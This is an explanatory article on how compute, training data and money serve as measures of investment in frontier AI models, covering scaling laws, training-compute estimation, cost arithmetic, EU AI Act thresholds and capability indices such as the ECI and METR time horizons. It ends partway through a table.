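# Compute, data and money as measures of investment in frontier AI models

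## What "investment" in an AI model can mean

Building a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, takes computing operations, training data and money. Researchers, investors and governments use each of these as a measure of investment to explain past progress, to forecast the next few years and, in some laws, to identify the models that need closer supervision. Simple arithmetic links the three measures, but they grow at different rates and leave out different things, so a statement that is true of one can be false of another.

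In *Three Observations*, an influential short post on the economics of AI from February 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman writes about compute, data and money without distinguishing between them. He first observes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the "log of the resources used to train and run it", and says these resources are chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. On a logarithmic rule, going from 10 units of resources to 100 brings the same gain as going from 1 to 10. In the next sentence Altman switches to money, writing that it appears one can spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get continuous, predictable gains. In his third observation he writes of "exponentially increasing investment", which he sees no reason to expect to stop soon.

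Compute and money are not interchangeable measures of investment, because the number of operations a dollar buys changes over time. Altman's second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. That figure is for running a model rather than training one, but anyone who puts dollars on the horizontal axis still has to specify which year's dollars they are and what they bought.

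### The basic terms

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in this function, and a frontier model has many billions of them. Training runs tokens through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. One such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

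In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant or agent. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that scores well. Inference means running the finished model. Every answer uses additional compute, and long reasoning before an answer uses much more.

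Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text that its developer held out of training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that typically gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a loss of about 2.1, which falls to about 1.4 if the chance is one in four.

Loss matters here because Altman appeals to "scaling laws", and the standard ones are about loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and compute, provided that the other inputs were not limiting the model. But the exponents differ, so ten times the compute, spent in the best way, cuts loss by about 11 percent, while ten times the data,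 for a model large enough to use it, cuts loss by about 20 percent. The effect of "ten times the resources" therefore depends on which resource increases, even in the research that Altman's claim rests on.

A power law also differs slightly from a logarithm, in which each tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by the same amount. Under a power law the reductions shrink. If each tenfold increase removes 11 percent of the remaining loss, a loss of 3.00 falls to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. Over a modest range the two curves are hard to tell apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, writes the law with a single symbol for the input, which "may denote model size, data, or compute", and treats the law as a local empirical fit whose slope can change from one regime to another. Money does not appear in these equations and enters only through the price of computing.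 Linking loss to anything one would call intelligence requires separate evidence.

### Three measures at three levels

Each measure also depends on whether it covers a single model, the whole research programme behind it, or the company.

| Level | Compute | Data | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Operations that produce the released model | Tokens that the model trains on | Cost of the chips for the length of the run |
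| Development programme | Experiments, data generation and failed runs as well | Data gathered or generated and then rejected as well | The wider computing bill, plus researchers and data |
| Whole company | Inference for customers as well | Data held for all products | All operating costs, and sometimes buildings and long contracts |

The final training run is the run, or series of runs, that produces the model a company releases. Before it begins, developers run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data (text that a model writes for use in training), test which ideas work and train models they never release, as *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes. All of this counts as development compute. Final runs accounted for roughly a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024.

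The right level depends on the purpose. Somebody who wants to know what it would take to repeat a known recipe needs the cost of the final run. The cost of the development programme covers finding the recipe, and Denain and Wu point out that a competitor could skip much of that programme by learning from the leaders which ideas work. Comparing one developer's annual research budget with the chip bill for a rival's final run produces an enormous gap, but most of it may come from the mismatch of levels.

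Measuring investment in even a single model requires deciding which work to count. The European Commission (2025) made this decision for the EU's AI Act, which attaches duties to models above certain amounts of training compute. Its guidelines count pretraining, post-training and the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. They exclude exploratory research, failed data experiments whose results the developer discards, safety tests, and the training of auxiliary models that score answers during reinforcement learning. A developer who spends a year on experiments and then trains one small, efficient model therefore has a low compute figure, however much the experiments cost.

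Much of an AI company's spending does not go toward training models. The research group Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, less than half of which was for research computing. The rest went to staff, serving customers and other costs. Total expenses can therefore rise because a company has more users or because its training runs are larger.

### Yearly spending and accumulated assets

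Money figures also differ in whether they measure flows, such as a year's spending, or stocks, such as the value of buildings and chips that a company already owns. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the owner spreads the up-front sum evenly over five years (a simplification, since buildings outlast chips), the yearly cost is about $8.5 billion. Both $38 billion and $8.5 billion a year fairly describe the cost of the same site. Adding one company's spending on building the site to another company's rent for using it would count the same chips twice.

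Contractual commitments are a third kind of figure. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing shows a computing expense of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and commitments of $542–567 billion for future computing and infrastructure. The commitments are about a hundred times the quarterly expense, but they cover computing that has not yet been used to train any model, and some of the contracts run for as long as twenty years.

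Commitments are also hard to add up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion from the same filing. Forlini also lists deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion and data-centre lease payments of $125.2 billion. Adding both to the lower total gives $788–813 billion, which may account for the difference. Capital raised measures something else. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so a chart of money raised would show a huge investment in AI that had mostly not happened.

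Compute can also be measured as a stock or a flow. From the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres, Epoch AI estimates that the company has a stock of chips equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia processor. If each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they could perform 6 × 10²⁴ operations in about two and a half hours, enough to train a substantial model, as the next example shows. But the stock only limits how much computation a company could do in a given time. The number of operations used to train a particular model depends on how many chips were used, for how long, and how efficiently.

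### From tokens to operations to dollars

The link between data and compute comes from counting what happens to one token. As the token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to change every parameter so as to reduce the error. This takes about twice as many operations, because the computer has to trace the error back through the layers and also find each parameter's share in it. Two plus four makes six, and so Kaplan and colleagues arrive at the rule that most estimates still use:

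training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. It leaves out the operations that relate the tokens of a passage to one another. These are negligible when the network's width (the number of values used to represent each token) is well above a twelfth of the passage's length in tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used passages of 1,024 tokens, so the threshold was about 85. For passages of 120,000 tokens it would be 10,000, and the rule could badly undercount the operations.

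"Training tokens" here means tokens processed, including repeats. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model makes 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens, which counts as about 10 trillion training tokens in the formula.

The formula also shows that training compute and data, which Altman lists side by side, overlap. The number of tokens is one of the factors in compute, so counting both as independent inputs counts the data twice. Compute need not rise in step with data, though, because a model trained on more tokens can have fewer parameters. In two more of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model used eleven times the data but only 1.7 times the compute, because it had less than a sixth of the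 parameters.

Post-training further weakens the link between compute and the amount of training data. Suppose a model generates 100 answers of equal length and its developer trains it on the best ten. The Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. Generation requires only forward passes, which take two operations per parameter per token, while training takes six. Generating the 100 answers therefore uses 200 units of compute, and training on the best ten uses 60.

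To get from operations to money, one asks how long the chips must run and what an hour of their time costs:

cost = training compute ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform in an hour, which is the manufacturer's per-second figure multiplied by 3,600. Utilisation is the fraction of that maximum the chips achieve during training. They lose the rest waiting for data, memory and other chips.

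Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip would need 1.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 4.2 million hours. A developer could instead rent about 5,800 chips for thirty days and, at $2 per chip-hour, would pay $8.3 million.

Now let the developer double the tokens while the price of a chip-hour falls to $1. Data and compute have doubled, and the bill is still $8.3 million. By two of the measures investment in the model has grown by 100 percent, and by the third it has not grown at all. Other changes pull the measures apart in other directions:

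| Plan | Training tokens | Training compute | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 million | $8.3 million |
| Twice the tokens, chips at half the price | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.3 million | $8.3 million |
| Twice the tokens, half the parameters | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 million | $8.3 million |
| Original plan, half the utilisation | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.3 million | $16.7 million |

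The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and the model in the second plan would cross that threshold at no extra cost. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, lists among the advantages of compute as a regulatory measure that it tracks both a model's capabilities and its developer's financial resources. Compute can track those resources only as long as someone keeps adjusting for the price of an operation.

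The dollar figure is also the least certain of the three, even when a model's compute is known exactly. In their conversions, Denain and Wu assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, utilisation of 15 to 35 percent in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Those ranges put the cost of the invented model between about $7 million and $34 million. The $8.3 million above is near the bottom because it implies utilisation of about 40 percent. Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, since much of the work is generating answers, so a shift towards post-training raises the price per operation.

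### One history, several trend lines

Rearranging the cost formula gives compute as spending multiplied by the operations that a dollar buys. Growth rates multiply in the same way:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar

In the invented example, spending stayed the same and operations per dollar doubled, so compute doubled. In Epoch AI's (2026) estimates for the real industry, training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.49-fold. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in the compute of frontier language models. The match is looser than it looks, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020, and neither chip performance nor price measures how well developers use the chips. Epoch AI also finds that training runs have grown about 1.4-fold longer each year. This calculation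 counts the added length as spending, since a developer pays for each chip for more hours.

The other formula gives the growth in data. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers divide the increase equally between parameters and tokens, each grows about 2.2-fold. Developers can choose a different split. Under the recipe that Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020, which put most new compute into larger models, tokens would grow only about 1.5-fold.

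Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year, spending 3.5-fold and tokens 2.2-fold, and that the best models gain 40 points on some scale of capability over four years. Compute has then grown 625 times, spending about 150 times and tokens about 23 times. An analyst who plots capability against compute will report a gain of about 14 points for every tenfold increase in investment. Using spending instead gives 18 points, and using tokens gives 29. All three results are correct, and all three lines fit equally well, because each input grew at a steady rate and could stand in for time. Better training methods also let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, but none of the plots shows their effect separately, so it is included in whichever slope the analyst reports.

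Fitting capability to spending and fitting it to compute give different forecasts when a growth rate changes. If chips stopped improving and spending kept rising 3.5-fold a year, compute would also rise only 3.5-fold. An analyst who had fitted capability to spending would still expect 10 points a year, while one who had fitted it to compute would expect a little under 8.

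## Choosing the measure of capability

An analyst who reports a gain of 14 points for every tenfold increase in compute has already chosen what the points measure. If the analyst makes that choice after seeing the data, some pairing of test and input will almost certainly give a straight line, because there are dozens of tests and all three inputs grew steadily. Choosing the measure first keeps the analyst from picking a test because it fits, and establishes in advance which results would count against the claim. Pretraining loss is one candidate, but it measures how well a model predicts text, and most people who talk about capability mean how well a model performs tasks.

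The simplest measure of task performance is the percentage score on one benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. A benchmark also can't separate models that are too weak to solve any of its problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Even if capability rose at a steady rate, the score on a single benchmark would therefore rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off.

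### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho and colleagues devised the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which joins many benchmarks into one scale. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point, and it is steep when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard.

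In the 2025 paper GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini is roughly halfway between the other two. On three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 4, the formula gives these scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | o1-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (D = 1) | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Medium (D = 2) | 17% | 65% | 93% |
| Hard (D = 3) | 0.4% | 3.4% | 19.8% |

For GPT-4 on the medium benchmark, 4 × (1.60 − 2) is −1.6, and σ(−1.6) is about 0.17. Two nearly equal steps in capability look like stagnation on the easy benchmark and like sharp acceleration on the hard one, where the score rises by 3 points and then by 16.

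Researchers estimate capability by working backwards from benchmark scores. Reversing the curve turns scores of 17 and 93 percent into about −1.6 and 2.6. Dividing the difference of 4.2 by the slope of 4 gives a capability gap of 1.05, whatever the benchmark's difficulty. Overlapping tests also allow researchers to compare models that never took the same one. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and had a computer search for the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores.

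The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does halving them all while doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one original unit equals about 24 points.

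A single number does not show how models specialise. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall capability predicted. Several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, while Gemini models did better. A high ECI also does not guarantee that a model can do useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group's list of publications, summarises a November 2026 trial of six models on real tasks from its own office. None of the six, which included the two models with the highest ECI, met the standard for an employee.

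That month Epoch AI also changed how it computes the index. The older method found one best-fitting value for each capability. The new Bayesian method, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives a probability distribution over plausible values. This yields better-justified error ranges and lets Epoch AI compare two models directly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 changed by only about one point on average. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score so far at 174, compared with 169 for Astra.

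Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that perfect scores are still a problem. No finite capability produces a score of exactly 100 percent on a logistic curve, so a statistician may clip a perfect score, replacing it with a slightly lower one. With a slope of 4, clipping to 99.9 percent instead of 99 percent raises the capability implied by that one result by about 14 ECI points. A model's other results reduce the effect, but a frontier model has more perfect scores than most.

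### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given chance of success, usually 50 percent. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, explains that people with relevant expertise attempt the tasks and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person does not dominate the result. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. When METR has no successful attempt at a task, it estimates the time.

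The shortest tasks, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a data file takes several minutes, and repairing a neural network with scrambled internal representations takes about eight hours. Almost all the tasks involve software, partly because a program can check the answers.

AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to their successes and failures:

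chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, β is a slope, and h is the model's horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50 percent. The formula is the same as the ECI formula, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50 percent chance of success on tasks that take a human two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes to do them.

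METR needs tasks that the model fails to locate the 50 percent point, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and for most of those METR had guessed how long people would need instead of measuring it. With so few failures on long tasks, a curve with a much longer horizon would fit the results almost as well.

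Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR extended its tests in November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

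The time horizon's growth rate is more certain than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis including uncertainty in the human times. An error as large as the usual spread between people shifted every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. One possible bias remains untested. If METR's stronger testers took on the harder tasks, METR has underestimated the length of those tasks, and the true doubling time could differ from the estimate.

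### When progress sped up

Epoch AI finds that growth on both scales sped up in 2024, by 90 percent for the best ECI score in April and by 40 percent for time horizons in October. In September of that year, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By a later estimate, the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among others.

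Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks for this speed-up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and compared how well each predicted the following six months. On the first three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so there is stronger evidence that progress sped up than for any particular shape of curve.

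WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. But the WeirdML results cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so they cannot establish that other abilities sped up as well.

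The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is also weaker evidence than it looks. If test designers added more multistep reasoning problems just as developers began to train models for them, both measures could change slope at the same time because their contents had changed. The WeirdML result is consistent with this explanation too.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also have each sped up once, about a year apart, which the industry-wide trend could obscure. Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check. OpenAI's best score rose by only about 2 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. It jumped by 8 points with o1-mini that September, then rose by about 15 points a year until GPT-5 and by 16.5 points a year from then until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in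 September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

METR reached a similar result for Anthropic with access to the company's internal evidence. It found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR tentatively attributes most of the change to AI doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check that explanation.

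A chart of the industry's best score shows only the leading company at each date. If the two companies began improving faster at different dates, a single line fitted to that score against total investment averages over changes that happened within particular companies.

### Does a point mean the same everywhere?

Calculating growth rates like these assumes that a one-point gain at 130 equals a one-point gain at 160, which is true only because of the choice of curve. Under the logistic formula, each one-point gain multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers on a given benchmark by the same factor. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

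Switching from the ECI to hours changes the picture far more. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. Their formula is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Measured by time horizon, GPT-4 scores about 4 minutes, o1-mini 30 minutes and GPT-5 three hours. The steps from GPT-4 to o1-mini and from o1-mini to GPT-5, which were nearly equal on the earlier measure of capability, become gains of about 26 minutes and two and a half hours.

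The choice of measure affects Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 of their units a year, while training compute grows about fivefold. Attributing the whole gain to compute, as a simple plot does, implies that each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.8 units. This matches Altman's claim and looks like diminishing returns. On the other scale, the same tenfold increase makes the time horizon about 18 times as long, which looks like increasing returns. Both descriptions cover the same models and compute, so the finding that capability is linear in the logarithm of investment depends partly on using the ECI to measure it.

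Hours at least have a true zero, but progress measured in hours can look very different from progress measured in doublings. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. That increase is larger than all previous AI progress when measured in hours, but it is only a little more than one doubling. Doublings also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

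Several conclusions do not depend on the units. Stretching or compressing a scale does not change the order of the models, and GPT-5 beats o1-mini on all three of the invented benchmarks. Time lags also stay the same. If a company's new model matches a rival's model from eight months earlier, it is eight months behind on any such scale, whereas a gap of eight points could become almost any number. The amounts of compute that two models needed to reach the same score do not depend on the units either, so researchers can use the ECI to estimate gains in efficiency.

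Smoothly rescaling a measure of capability doesn't change the date of a sharp break in its trend. It also doesn't change the ratio of the growth rates just before and just after the break, because it multiplies both by the same factor. Rescaling can remove a gradual acceleration, however, because the right scale can turn any smooth rising curve into a straight line.

A bend in the measurement scale can create an apparent break in a trend or hide a real one. Fithian's result implies that the time horizon has such a bend at around 30 minutes, a length that Rein estimates the best models reached in about spring 2024. Doublings were easier before that point than after it, so correcting for the bend should make the 2024 acceleration larger than 40 percent.

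## Counting training compute

Comparing capability with training compute requires a FLOP figure for every model. Developers of the most capable models usually keep this figure secret for competitive reasons, so most figures in public charts are outsiders' estimates.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

An outsider who knows a model's size and the amount of text it processed can use the rule of six operations per parameter per token. One who knows about the hardware can work from the chips instead:

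training compute ≈ number of chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second × utilisation

Epoch AI tried both methods on Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Meta trained the model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta also reported using 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, a chip with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 40 percent, that comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, 8 percent less than the first estimate.

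The methods agree less well on Llama 3-70B, released the following year. The estimate from tokens and parameters is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the estimate from chips is 9.8 × 10²⁴, so Epoch AI used their geometric mean, 7.9 × 10²⁴. The estimates would match if the chips had achieved 28 percent utilisation rather than the 43 percent that Epoch AI assumed, or if some of the reported chip-hours were not spent training the final model.

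The token method can give a badly wrong estimate if the outsider uses the wrong parameter count. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few sections of the network. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 10.2 trillion tokens, so the correct count is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all the parameters would give 1.4 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as much.

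The length of the training run is often the least reliable input to the hardware method. Databricks disclosed that it trained DBRX on 3,072 H100s and that the whole process took three months, but those months included evaluation and safety testing. Counting all three months as training at 40 percent utilisation would give 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3.6 times the figure calculated from parameters and tokens. An estimate based only on how many chips a company owns is even less reliable, because the total doesn't show how small a share the final run used.

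For closed models, at least one of the inputs is usually a guess. Zhipu AI disclosed how many tokens it used to train GLM-4 but not how large the model was, so Epoch AI used a speculative figure of 200 billion parameters and allowed for a tenfold error in either direction. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵.

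Epoch AI based its estimate of Mistral Large's training compute on a press report that training had cost less than €20 million. At €1.90 per chip-hour and 30 percent utilisation, €20 million buys 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because this compute figure was calculated from the cost, it can't help test whether compute or money predicts capability better.

The hardware method also depends on the precision of the numbers used in training. Computers can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and chips calculate faster with 8-bit numbers. The speed usually doubles, but Nvidia's new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, according to Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of frontier models, in a comment on the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). An outsider who assumes 16-bit arithmetic when the developer used 8-bit will report half the true number of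 operations, or less than a quarter on a Rubin chip. The token method gives the same total at either precision, because each parameter takes part in the same number of multiplications and additions.

A FLOP total also counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit operation, although the 8-bit operation takes half the chip time or less. Two developers could therefore each report 10²⁶ FLOP even if one paid for twice as many chip-hours as the other.

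### Why compute became the standard measure

Despite these errors, compute has a theoretical advantage over parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found a power law that predicts loss from compute alone, assuming the developer divides the compute optimally between parameters and tokens. Their laws for parameters and for data each hold only when the other input is plentiful.

Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, in a joint analysis of compute-based AI policy, point out that compute also has practical advantages. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it is comparable across organisations. When EU lawmakers were drafting the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, so a count based on parameters and pretraining tokens captured nearly all of it. More compute also reliably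 meant a larger model, more data and better performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that regulators turned to compute because developers were reaching higher capabilities through ever larger training runs.

The long-run trend also made training compute appealing as a measure. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of notable AI models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling in less than six months. Its table of regression results gives 4.7, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 4.3 to 5.2. This small difference compounds to nearly a factor of two over ten years, with the lower rate multiplying compute by 2.7 million and the higher one by 5.3 million.

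The regression covers 428 models of every kind, including systems for vision, games and biology, and publication date explains only 60 percent of the variation in the logarithm of compute. A weather model trained with 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP and xAI's Grok 4, trained with 5.0 × 10²⁶, or about 50,000 times as much, appeared within four weeks of each other in the summer of 2025. The trend therefore describes notable models in general, not the frontier. However, training compute for the largest language models grew at close to the same rate, averaging about 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 in May 2020, at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, to Grok 4 in July 2025.

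Training compute grows so fast that rough estimates are good enough for some purposes. At 4.4-fold a year, an error of a factor of two equals less than six months of growth, and the whole confidence interval for GPT-4 spans about fourteen months of growth. Errors of this size hardly matter on a chart covering fifteen years, but they are a serious problem when comparing two models released in the same spring.

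### Compute against benchmark scores

In 2025 Epoch AI plotted estimated training compute against accuracy on two benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of hard science questions with four possible answers, so guessing earns about 25 percent. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little or no better than guessing, and some did worse because they mishandled the question format. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, which consists of difficult competition problems, accuracy rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, though with much more scatter.

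Newer models outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of compute. Epoch AI names DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 as examples, and its data contain others. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond. Thirteen months later, Llama 3.1-70B scored 45 percent, and Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with less than 40 percent as much compute.

Three models from Alibaba show how much the slope can miss even within one company. All have about 72 billion parameters.

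| Model | Release | Training compute | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B | February 2024 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 19% |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 58% |

Compute grew sixfold in under eight months. At 17 points per tenfold increase, that should have raised the score by about 13 points, but it rose by 39. Something besides the number of operations must have improved.

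The slopes also come from an incomplete sample, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for many of the best performers, including OpenAI's reasoning models. One of these, o1-mini, scored 81 percent on MATH Level 5, compared with 45 percent for Llama 3.1-405B, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Pretraining compute should predict performance worst for reasoning models, so leaving them out makes compute look like a better guide than it is.

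### What one total leaves out

Adding up all the operations in a training run assumes that an operation is worth about the same wherever in training it is used. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption. In a joint analysis by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 48 percent on GPQA Diamond and o1-high scores 77 percent. The two organizations' best guess is that o1-high is GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, which probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. If each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 12 points, gaining the same 29 points through pretraining would have required about 260 times as much compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1-high reason for longer before it answered, but the difference is still very large.

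DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives a cleaner measurement because it compares the same model's scores on the same test before and after reinforcement learning. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 percent to 71 percent after 8,000 steps. That training used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

Reasoning training could not keep using so little compute compared with pretraining for long. In 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at a tenth of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months. After four months it reaches about 60 percent of pretraining compute, and after eight months it is nearly four times pretraining compute. From then on, it can grow only as fast as the developer's total compute.

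During this change, the total could rank models in the wrong order. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic released, gives scores on the AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI. They can be set beside the compute estimates in Epoch AI's data:

| Model | Release | Estimated compute | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 127 |
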